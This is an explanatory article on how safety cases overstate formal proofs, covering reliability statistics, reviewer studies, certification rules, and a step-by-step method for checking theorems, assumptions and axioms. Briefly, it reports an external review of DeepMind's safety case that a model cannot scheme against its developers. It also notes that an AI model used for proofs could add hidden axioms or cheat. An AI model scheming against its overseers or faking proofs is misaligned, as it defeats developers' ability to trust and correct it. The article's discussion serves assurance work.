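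Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. Littlewood and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo showed that assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$, even if the two beliefs are not independent. But a safety case that quotes only the $10^{-8}$ leaves out a doubt of up to 15%, and does not show how high the failure probability could be if that doubt is justified.

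### Conservative claims for autonomous vehicles

No one can realistically claim that a whole car is perfect, so *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that an autonomous vehicle's failure rate cannot be zero and treats "safe enough" as the goal. Like related work, it combines a modest initial belief in the vehicle's safety, which might come partly from a proof, with evidence from driving.

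The method is conservative Bayesian inference. Before testing begins, assessors state only what they can justify about the unknown failure rate, such as "we are 90% confident that the vehicle meets its design goal". The calculation then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits this statement. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires assessors to specify the complete distribution before testing.

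Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to fatal accidents. Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence that the vehicle meets its goal $\varepsilon$, and $p$ the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. After $n$ miles without a fatal accident, 95% confidence requires approximately:

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)} \geq 19$$

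The 19 represents odds of 95 to 5. In their example, $p$ is the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, and the goal is 100 times lower:

| Starting point | Miles needed without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the vehicle meets the goal | 476 million |
| Standard test that ignores prior evidence | 275 million |

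Good evidence from before the road tests can therefore reduce the testing needed by hundreds of millions of miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, could contribute to the initial confidence. They would base the confidence level on the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to have no safety faults. About 30 fault-free examples would support 90% confidence, which is far more attainable than 30,000. A proof of the subsystem alone would still not justify 90% confidence in the whole vehicle, which also depends on its sensors and brakes.

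If the method starts with only this initial belief, no number of accident-free miles can support a claim that the vehicle is safer than its design goal.

Moving to a new city weakens the evidence. If the vehicle has driven the 69 million miles in one city and assessors are 99% confident that the next city is no more dangerous, they need another 19 million miles there. If they are only 80% confident, they need 170 million, more than the first city required, because the initial confidence in the design goal applied only to the first city.

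In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assumed 80% initial confidence in each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a company could not avoid summer testing by collecting more winter data.

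Calculations that look cautious can still be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. If its log records two failures but not their kinds, an assessor might simply count them. In one comparison, confidence based on this count grew as the monitor kept working without further failures, but confidence stayed at zero when the analysis distinguished the two kinds and used equally limited initial beliefs. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest result.

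They also tested the assumption that each decision by the monitor is independent of the last. If there is some doubt about independence, a long run without failures raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it, because the vehicle may have spent that time in easy conditions.

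## How reviewers and certification rules weigh formal evidence

Calculations like these start from numbers that people choose, such as an assessor's confidence in a proof. If a theorem impresses assessors more than it should, those numbers will be too high. No published experiment seems to have tested how professional reviewers judge a safety case containing an overstated proof, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

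### An irrelevant equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. The participants were 200 Americans recruited online, all with a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100.

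One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation for "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and it had nothing to do with either abstract. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without:

| Field of degree | People | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
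| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The effect was statistically significant overall and in the last two fields. It was modest compared with individual differences, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

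This result is only weak evidence about expert safety reviewers. Most people who assess safety-critical software have technical degrees, and the average effect in that group was slightly negative. The group had 69 people, and the margin of error runs from about −6 to +3 points, so a large positive effect is unlikely. The task also took only about five minutes. The equation was nonsense, whereas a proof in a safety case is usually valid and relevant to something.

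The result is more worrying for the managers and operators who read only a summary of the case. It may also apply to engineers outside their own specialism, since a mechanical engineer may not be an expert in temporal logic. Eriksson cites a similar study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. However, Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training was what protected the science graduates.

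Engineers tend to think well of formal verification. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, 37% of participants answered that formal verification "very probably" makes a system safer and 34% that it "definitely" does. This is reasonable as a general opinion, but a reviewer can't use it to judge how much a particular theorem adds.

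### Checking whether a specification is good enough

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 participants a task closer to a reviewer's, judging rules for a team of robots in a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express measured quantities and exact times. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

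On average, the participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have averaged about 50%. The participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Writing the rules out in English did not significantly improve accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only problem.

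Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Those with greater familiarity tended to score somewhat higher, but these 13 people were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The group was small, and its members were new to the game and had no model checker to search for losing plans, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a trained reviewer with proper tools would do.

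Earlier studies that Siu and colleagues summarise had similar results. Computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, sometimes reverted to everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from students and researchers who knew LTL, and found that they too had more trouble when the correct answer was "no", which is the case safety reviewers most need to get right.

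### Fallacies in real safety cases

A reviewer who fully understands a theorem still has to judge the argument built on it. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for mistakes in three real safety cases, two for European air traffic control and one for a Swiss radioactive waste store. Two of the researchers read each case independently, then agreed on a list of 45 fallacies.

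Two reviewers separately listed the fallacies in a safety case for flying aircraft closer together vertically. One found 15 and the other 18, with only four in common. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. But each reviewer also found two passages with ambiguous language, and they were not the same two.

Greenwell and colleagues combined these findings with five general catalogues of fallacies to produce a list of 33 for safety arguments. None of the three cases was about verified software, but several of the fallacies describe the misuse of proofs very well:

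| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example with a formal result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplification | The argument cites evidence from a model without showing that the model matches the system | A developer uses an RSS proof that assumes dry-road braking to support a claim about icy roads |
| Fallacious composition | The argument infers a property of the whole from its parts and ignores how they interact | Separate proofs of TTP/C's clock and membership algorithms become a claim about the network |
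| Omission of key evidence | The argument leaves out something needed to establish the claim | A safety case cites seL4's proofs but not which version is installed |
| Equivocation | One word has two meanings | "Stop" is a software mode in the warehouse robot's proof and a standstill in the claim |

Little is known about whether reviewers would catch these errors. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether the list helped, but gave no results. Their own two reviewers found few of the same problems, which suggests that one person reviewing alone would miss many.

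Outside reviewers can find serious faults if they check every step of a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications for steps in the argument and unresolved doubts. A review of a single case can't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

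People who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that earlier researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of it. One experienced practitioner told Rushby of a fear that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any case after probing its minor details, and a long proof has many of these.

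### Writing the argument itself in logic

One proposed remedy is to write the safety argument in symbols and have software check that the top claim follows from the others. The symbols stand for claims such as "the system handles hazard H1". This differs from proving things about the system itself. A proof about a thrust-reverser controller, for example, is a piece of evidence.

Rushby argued for this in 2010. Real safety cases are very large, and he asked readers to imagine altering a sound one slightly so that its conclusion no longer followed. How confident could anyone be that a human reviewer would notice? He wrote Michael Holloway's example with three hazards in the language of the PVS theorem prover. In simplified form, the main rule is:

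$$\text{appropriate} \,\wedge\, \text{handles}(H1) \,\wedge\, \text{handles}(H2) \,\wedge\, \text{handles}(H3) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe}$$

"Appropriate" means that the safety claim suits the system and its setting. A separate rule connects each premise to a document. For H1, where $d$ is the report of the proof, it amounts to:

$$\text{good\_doc}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{handles}(H1)$$

Reviewers who approve the report add $\text{good\_doc}(d)$ as an axiom. PVS then checks the whole argument in seconds and lists every approval the conclusion depends on. Reviewers can also remove an assumption to see whether the conclusion still follows. Rushby wanted software to handle the routine logic so that experts could concentrate on questions he did not expect it to judge, such as whether the list of hazards was complete.

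Checking of this kind would not by itself expose an overstated proof. Suppose the report proves that the controller eliminates H1 only if the on-ground signal is accurate. The rule for H1 leaves this condition out, and PVS would accept it because people supply the rule as an axiom. A careful author would write:

$$\text{good\_doc}(d) \,\wedge\, \text{signal\_accurate} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{handles}(H1)$$

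PVS would not derive "safe" until someone supplied support for the signal's accuracy. Formalising an argument can keep people from losing track of an assumption, but only once someone has noticed it.

Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising safety or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, and none gave substantial evidence for that claim. The survey excluded papers that used proofs only as evidence, so its findings do not count against proofs about systems.

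Software can reliably find formal fallacies, which are visible in the form of an argument whatever its words mean. One is to use the conclusion as a premise. Another is to reason that a sensor has failed because a warning light is on, when the only premise is that the light comes on if the sensor fails. But Graydon found no evidence that such mistakes are common in safety cases, or that human reviewers miss them. One of the twenty papers cited the faults that Greenwell and colleagues had found, but none of those was strictly formal. Graydon gives an example of a bad rule that a checker would accept:

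$$\text{code\_reviewed} \,\wedge\, \text{unit\_tests\_passed} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{meets\_deadlines}$$

Code review and unit tests do not show that a program finishes on time, but only someone who understands the notation can object.

Formalisation can also add errors. In two of the papers, the formal rules for GSN, a graphical notation for safety arguments, prohibit one goal from directly supporting another. Graydon points out that the GSN standard explicitly allows this. Fewer people can read a formalised argument, and if that led to more safety mistakes than the checker prevented, formalisation would make systems less safe.

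Graydon's survey found no evidence that formalisation has a benefit, but it does not show that there is none. One person selected the papers, all of which date from 2014 or earlier. Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey who openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis, and Rushby called experiments the most important task for the future.

Later tools have mostly combined logic with ordinary prose. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) presents a language for doing this, and accepts that nobody can fully formalise a safety case because people validate its models informally. *Understanding* (2026) discusses a tool that generates parts of cases from reusable theories. It warns that checking such a theory may take as much understanding as reviewing the case, and that reviewers given a finished product may miss out on the discussions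 that reveal unexpected problems. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating review, notes that reviewing a case takes considerable expertise, and that authors sometimes assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Certification rules can prevent some overstatement by settling in advance what a proof counts for. DO-333, published in 2011, does this for aircraft. It is the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software. Under DO-178C, developers turn the system's requirements into more detailed software requirements, then into source code, and then into executable object code, the instructions that run on the aircraft's computer. They use reviews, analyses and tests to show that each product complies with the one before.

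Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that the draft supplement applied only when developers used formal analysis in place of some of the testing. The results had to be at least as good as those of the conventional approach. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (FAS, 2020), a paper from an industry forum on aeronautical software, describes how developers can claim credit for proofs about object code. The credit counts towards two sets of objectives, one on whether the code meets its requirements and the other on whether the verification was thorough enough.

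Take the rule that thrust reversers stay off in flight. Developers would normally test the software with a selection of inputs. A proof that covers every input could replace those tests, provided that the developers justify several things:

- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, so it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- The assumptions are reasonable, for example those about the range of the input data or the behaviour of the computer.
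- If the proof is about source code, the property also holds for the object code.

Replacing tests with proofs also removes a way to find code that no requirement calls for. Developers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches may have no requirement behind it. A proof doesn't run the code, so it doesn't provide this measurement. A controller could obey the reverser rule and also contain a forgotten maintenance command that blanks a cockpit display. DO-333 therefore sets alternative objectives, under which developers have to show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or unused parts.

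Developers must always run some tests on the target computer to show that the software and hardware work together. A proof relies on a model of the processor and its connections, but a test on the real equipment can reveal a program that runs too slowly or an input wired to the wrong pin. If a rule like this had applied to VIPER, the chip would still have needed testing despite the advertised proof.

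DO-333 thus directly addresses unstated assumptions and the gap between source code and machine code. It does not establish that the aircraft's own requirements are right, because DO-178C starts from them. It also does not convert a proof into a failure rate. Rushby notes that there is no clear justification for matching even the strictest level of software development to a failure probability. A manufacturer that satisfies DO-333 can accurately claim that a proof replaced certain tests, which is much weaker than claiming that the software is safe.

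Developers have been slow to use the supplement. Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of consensus on how to apply it a major obstacle and describes a detailed process for SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. NASA also expected developers to need more guidance, according to its *DO 333 case studies* page. In 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples for applicants and certification authorities.

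### Britain's retreat from compulsory proof

The British Ministry of Defence went much further than DO-333 in its 1991 interim standard, Def Stan 00-55, which required formal specification and proof for safety-critical software. In 2004 a new issue of Def Stan 00-56 replaced it and left the choice of methods to the contractor. The 2007 issue, which Graydon quotes, calls for evidence "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system", the system's complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Contractors can still offer a proof, but they must argue that it is relevant.

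When proof is compulsory, a contractor can satisfy the rule by proving something that matters little, and the existence of the proof may count for more than its content. If proof is optional, the result depends on the reviewer, and even Greenwell's two careful readers disagreed widely. Rushby compares detailed standards with safety cases in a similar way. Standards draw on long experience and guarantee a minimum of care, but they change slowly and may fit a new system badly. A safety case can fit the system exactly, but has less collective judgement behind it.

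### Automated vehicles and machine learning in aircraft

Rules for automated vehicles have followed the later British approach. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many topics the case must address. It does not require formal methods or set a particular failure rate.

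UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold in service. These indicators can directly track the assumptions behind a proof. For a car with an RSS proof, one indicator could be how often its braking falls short of the value in the formula.

The UN rules of June 2026 combine the manufacturer's safety case with tests on tracks and public roads, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Neither these rules nor UL 4600 has an equivalent of DO-333's detailed conditions for replacing tests with proofs, so assessors have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a theorem that a manufacturer submits.

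Machine learning fits DO-178C poorly because developers cannot trace each network parameter to a requirement. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its approach, learning assurance, calls for evidence about the training data, the training process, the finished model and the conditions in which the model will operate. A formal robustness result could support a claim about the finished model. But for a network that recognises runways, developers would still need data and flight tests to show that the images in the proof represent the runways and weather that pilots will meet.

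The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for assuring the safety of AI also suggests that AI could generate certification documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025) cite this suggestion in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* as one reason they set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

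## How a reviewer can find the gap

The rules for automated vehicles leave assessors to decide how much weight to give a theorem. They can do this in seven steps, most of which need only documents the developer should already have.

| Step | Reason | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the exact theorem | Summaries drop conditions | The name of a tool or method instead of a statement |
| 2. Name the object it is about, and the version | A later change can invalidate the proof | "The supervisor", with no file, date or build settings |
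| 3. List every assumption, stated and unstated | The result carries over only if they all hold | "There are none" |
| 4. Find the evidence for each assumption | The proof takes them for granted | A reference back to the proof |
| 5. Trace what lies between the model and the running system | Translators, compilers and hardware can all change behaviour | "The programmers followed the model" |
| 6. Compare the safety case's sentence with the theorem, word by word | Familiar words can hide a change of subject | A physical object in the sentence where the theorem has a variable |
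| 7. Ask what observation would show each assumption to be false, and who watches for it | Assumptions can fail after approval | "That can't happen", or no named person |

The word-by-word comparison comes late because a reviewer who does not yet know the assumptions can't tell which words lack support.

### Reading the theorem and its model

Some theorems are short enough to read in full. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, prove this one about a robot driving along a corridor:

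$$d \geq 0 \,\wedge\, V \geq 0 \,\wedge\, \varepsilon \geq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; [(\text{ctrl};\, \text{plant})^*]\; d \geq 0$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $V$ is the robot's maximum speed and $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between two runs of its controller. The brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means that the controller (ctrl) and the physical motion (plant) can alternate any number of times. In words, a robot that starts clear of obstacles never drives through one.

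The three conditions before the arrow are trivial. The assumptions that matter are inside the two programs:

- The robot changes speed instantly, so braking takes no distance.
- The distance shrinks only because the robot moves, so obstacles stand still.
- The controller always runs again within $\varepsilon$.

A reviewer who looked only to the left of the arrow would miss all of these assumptions. With a maximum speed of 1.5 m/s and a controller that runs every 0.1 s, the model lets the robot continue at full speed with only 0.15 m to spare, but the warehouse robot would need 0.75 m to brake from that speed. Bohrer and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. A reviewer should look for this kind of evidence in step 4, but theirs applies only to similar robots.

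### Where assumptions go missing

For their survey, Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They sorted the assumptions with 637 tags, since one assumption could belong to several categories:

| Category | Share of tags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the vehicle accurately enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Gusts of wind stay below a stated strength |
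| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes can deliver the force that the controller requests |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The camera detects at least a stated share of pedestrians |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee in the surveyed papers. A machine that moves among people can seldom be safe unless it senses them, yet only about 54 of the assumption tags concerned sensing or perception, roughly one for every two papers. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, although many of the systems used such networks. The survey covers assumptions that its team could find in the papers' text, so reviewers may find unstated assumptions in the categories with small shares.

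Li and colleagues give researchers four guidelines, which a reviewer can turn into requests to a developer:

- **Starting state:** State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the permitted starting states and how many there are.
- **Sensing and perception:** Give limits for noise, delay and lost readings, and minimum detection rates for anything critical to safety.
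- **Neural networks:** Report measurable properties, such as how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly.
- **Uncertainty:** Identify each source of randomness and give the accepted risk for each, as with the margins $\alpha$ and $\delta$.

They also recommend showing how weakening an assumption changes the guarantee. Applying the first guideline reveals a small gap even in the warehouse proof. The supervisor starts in Drive, so a robot switched on in front of a person can drive for one tick before the rule takes effect.

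The survey is a limited guide to real safety cases. It covers research papers, which may omit assumptions to save space. The search terms probably favoured papers about modelling and verification over papers about perception, and the survey excluded work on security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people. The team tagged the assumptions by hand, and the broadest tag, "system abstraction", may include some that belonged under sensing. A reviewer can use the percentages to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how many assumptions a particular safety case has left out.

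### Challenging the specification

A specification can be wrong even if every proof about it is correct. Rushby recommends challenging it by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that the tool finds counterexamples to statements that should fail. He reports that when researchers ran automated analysis on specifications that people had previously only read, including some from industry, they found flaws in most of them.

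The warehouse rule requires Stop at the tick after any tick with the signal on. Four challenges show how much it leaves open:

| Statement | Does it follow from the rule? | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| While the signal stays on, the supervisor stays in Stop from the second tick | Yes | The rule expresses the basic intention |
| The supervisor is never in Drive while the signal is on | No | It can be in Drive at the tick when the signal comes on |
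| Once the signal is off for good, the supervisor returns to Drive | No | A supervisor that never moved the robot would pass |
| After a detection, the supervisor stays in Stop until the person has left | No | If the signal drops out for one tick, the robot can start moving again |

The last answer could lead the engineers to change the design. If the signal flickers, the supervisor can switch between Stop and Drive at every tick, and the robot may never come to a halt. A better rule might require the signal to stay off for a full second before the robot moves.

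A reviewer can challenge a specification with a very simple test. Checking that zero expands to zero would have exposed the wrong formula in libcrux's specification, at least for most of the sizes in use.

Checking the definitions and theorem statements matters more when AI writes the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using an AI model to formalise cryptographic claims. The company's staff never caught the model adding hidden axioms or cheating in a proof, but they did find errors in the definitions and theorem statements. Some gave the attacker less information than a real one would have, and others reversed the order of "for every" and "there is". That order can decide whether a statement is true. "For every speed there is a distance within which the robot can stop" is true of any robot with working brakes, but "there is a distance within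 which the robot can stop from every speed" is false unless the robot's speed has a limit. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

### Re-running the proofs and searching for axioms

A reviewer should also confirm that the proofs exist and that the tool checks them. Kobeissi developed an audit for this purpose while studying libcrux. Red Sky Alliance summarises its four steps:

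1. Map the verification boundary by searching for annotations that exclude code from the proof and for build settings that accept whole modules unchecked.
2. Compare the specification with the published standard, especially its constants, required steps and limits on values.
3. Confirm that the tool sends each statement to a solver instead of accepting it by default.
4. Compare the documentation and marketing with the build settings.

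The audit requires only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. Reviewers can look for skipped proofs even if they can't write proofs themselves.

One libcrux module shows why it helps to compare several sources. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), a comment at the top of the file marked it "Lax", a mode that skips the real proof work. This contradicted the project's own table of verified modules. The default build would still have succeeded, so the reviewer has to find the setting that turns on full checking and rerun the proofs with it.

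Even full checking cannot test an axiom, a statement that the tool accepts without proof. These words often mark axioms or unfinished proofs:

| Proof language | Words to search for |
|---|---|
| F* | assume, admit, lax |
| Lean | axiom, sorry |
| Rocq | Axiom, Admitted |

Some tools make the search easier. PVS, for example, can list every axiom and definition that a theorem depends on. Engineers often use axioms to express assumptions about the world, so an axiom is not necessarily a mistake. But each one belongs on the list from step 3, with its own evidence.

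Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a specification that was meant to define the product of $x$ and $y$ but defined $x$ times $x$, so 3 times 4 came out as 9. The program itself multiplied correctly. The prover had no access to the faulty definition and relied on separate statements about multiplication, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, which the developers had entered without proof. Those statements were true of real multiplication but not of the definition, and re-running the prover would not have exposed the conflict.

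Unchecked axioms have also affected CompCert, the verified compiler. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, cites a bug in one of CompCert's verified functions that the proof missed because an axiom was invalid. The proof missed another bug because the specification required too little.

Assumptions that contradict each other are worse still, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Symbolic Software demonstrated this with a short program written as an example. The code sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line has the prover assume that the bit is clear. The prover then reported that it had proved everything. A reviewer can test for this by trying to prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1, at the same point in the code. If the proof succeeds, the proofs that depend on those assumptions are worthless. The assumptions may still conflict if the proof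 fails, because the tool may not have found the contradiction.

Succinct's page about a machine-checked cryptography paper is a good example of documentation for a reviewer. It gives the command that re-runs every proof and checks for added axioms. Succinct also warns there that nothing formally guarantees that the statements match the paper or any implementation, and that people must check this.

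### From the proof to the running system

Step 5 produces a list of everything that could make the running system behave differently from the model. VeriPhy's list is unusually short because its tools turn a verified model into an executable controller, with a proof for each stage. The tools also account for the difference between real numbers and computer arithmetic by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the exact value.

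Bohrer and colleagues list parts that users must still trust. These include about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers, a hand-written program that reads the proofs, and the tools that solve arithmetic problems. They also assume that the robot's unverified software cannot overwrite the verified controller's memory. Whoever installs the system has to ensure this, perhaps with a kernel such as seL4.

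Few products have such a chain of proofs, so most reviewers will need evidence from the running system. One option is to record what the system does and check each recorded step against the model. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, builds on a method that grades specifications against such recordings. A recorded step that the model forbids proves that the system and the model differ, but finding none shows only that they agreed in the situations recorded.

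Rushby suggests generating tests automatically from the most detailed specification and running them on the real equipment. If a final test fails, he would question the assurance of the whole system rather than just fix the bug.

Verified code may lose its guarantees when someone changes it, which is why Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts". A reviewer should therefore ask for a record that links the installed program to the exact source and settings used in the proof.

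### Monitors that check assumptions

Tests before approval cannot show that an assumption will still hold next year, so some systems check assumptions while they operate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor for these checks from the verified model, with a proof that the monitor is correct. Like ModelPlex, the older Simplex design switches to a safe fallback when a check fails. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex goes further by checking the physical part of the model as well as the controller's decisions.

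The monitor checks whether some run of the model leads from one set of values to the next. If so, the existing safety proof covers that step. If not, the proof no longer applies and the monitor starts a fallback action.

Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must not overflow. Let $m$ be the most it can hold, $x$ the amount in it now and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two runs of its controller. For a tank that holds 100 litres, contains 97 and has a controller that runs every 5 seconds, the model permits a net inflow of at most:

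$$\frac{m - x}{\varepsilon} = \frac{100 - 97}{5} = 0.6 \text{ litres per second}$$

If the controller requests 1 litre per second, the monitor rejects the request before the valve moves, because the tank could reach 102 litres. Suppose instead that the controller requests 0.6 litres per second. Five seconds later the tank should contain 100 litres, but the sensor reads 101, so water must be entering in a way the model leaves out. The monitor detects this only after the tank has overflowed.

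To act in time, the engineers need a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If unexpected water can enter at no more than 0.2 litres per second, they can restrict the controller to 0.4 litres per second. The tank then holds at most 97 + 5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 100 litres at the next check, when the controller can open the drain. Mitsch and Platzer accept that safety guarantees are impossible if the departure has no limit. A monitor therefore replaces the assumption that the model is exact with the weaker assumption that its error is limited, which still needs evidence.

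Monitors can also miss a problem that comes and goes between two readings if there is no limit on how far the system can depart from the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can observe only part of what is happening, but a monitor would still raise no alarm about a person the warehouse robot's detector misses.

A monitor must also allow for small errors, or it will keep raising false alarms. Bohrer and colleagues' monitor checks whether the measured motion is consistent with the robot's maximum speed. With a maximum of 1.5 m/s, such a check would detect a person walking at 1.4 m/s towards a robot at full speed, because the distance between them would shrink at 2.9 m/s. If the robot were moving at 0.1 m/s, the distance would shrink at 1.5 m/s and the check would pass, even though the person was moving.

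Sensors cannot check every assumption. *SoK* notes that five years after researchers proved that the seL4 kernel prevents unauthorised information flows, others discovered Spectre, an attack that exploits how processors run instructions before it is certain the program needs them. The kernel's code had not changed, and a monitor on the device would have detected nothing unusual. Assumptions like this have to be watched by a person who follows new research and has the authority to reopen the safety case.

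### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose that the safety case for the warehouse robot contains the sentence "the supervisor is formally verified never to drive near a person". The reviewer obtains the theorem and compares the two:

| Words in the sentence | What the proof covers |
|---|---|
| "the supervisor" | A model with two modes, in one version |
| "formally verified" | A search of every reachable state for violations of one rule |
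| "never" | At each tick that follows a tick with the signal on |
| "to drive" | To be in Drive mode |
| "near" | Within the 2 m setting of the detector |
| "a person" | The detector's signal |

Every part of the sentence claims more than the proof establishes. With an invented version number, an accurate replacement would be:

> A model checker searched every reachable state of the supervisor model, version 2.1. Whenever the "person within 2 m" signal is on at one tick, the supervisor is in Stop at the next.

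The safety case can then add the measured stopping distance and the detector's miss rate. It has to separately address the hazards these create, for example with a lower speed limit and a second sensor.

The remaining assumptions go into a plan for monitoring the robot in service, such as this one:

| Assumption | Observation that would show it to be false | Who watches |
|---|---|---|
| The installed program behaves like the model | A recorded step that the model forbids | Software engineers, who replay the logs each week |
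| Every tick ends on time | A late tick | A runtime monitor that stops the robot |
| The robot stops within 1.05 m of the signal | A longer stop in the log | Maintenance staff |
| The detector misses no more than 1 person in 1,000 | More people than expected whom only the second sensor reports | Safety staff, who count them each month |

At 500 encounters a day, the detector should miss about 15 people a month. If the second sensor catches most of them, the safety staff would probably notice a doubling of the detector's miss rate.

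To keep a sentence close to the original, the engineers would need a different theorem. Its model would have to include distance, braking and moving people, and it would have to assume a limit on how fast those people walk.

### Cost and fairness

A review like this takes time, and formal verification is already expensive. Dubray writes that developers seldom use it on production software because building and maintaining a model has historically cost more than it returns. If reviewers demand much more work, some developers may stop offering proofs.

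The review takes less work than it may seem, because the proof checker checks the inference steps and people can concentrate on the statements and settings around them, though they may still need an expert. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) describe how they reviewed a machine-checked cryptographic proof and the difficulties they met, hoping that more cryptographers will engage with such proofs.

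The reviewer's effort should also match the risk. Rushby argues against both making "heroic efforts" to remove every doubt and ignoring the doubts. If a proof supports a minor claim about a slow robot behind a fence, the reviewer may only need to read the theorem, check the version and correct the sentence. If a proof replaces tests of an aircraft's flight controls, the reviewer should carry out every step.

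A test result also depends on the version, the floor, the load and the person who decided what counts as a pass. Test reports rarely list their assumptions and reviewers rarely ask for them, so developers may object that this procedure holds proofs to a stricter standard than tests. If a robot completes 1,000 emergency stops without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below about 0.3% for similar stops, with 95% confidence. A manager who then writes "the brakes always work" has overstated the tests in much the same way as others overstate proofs.

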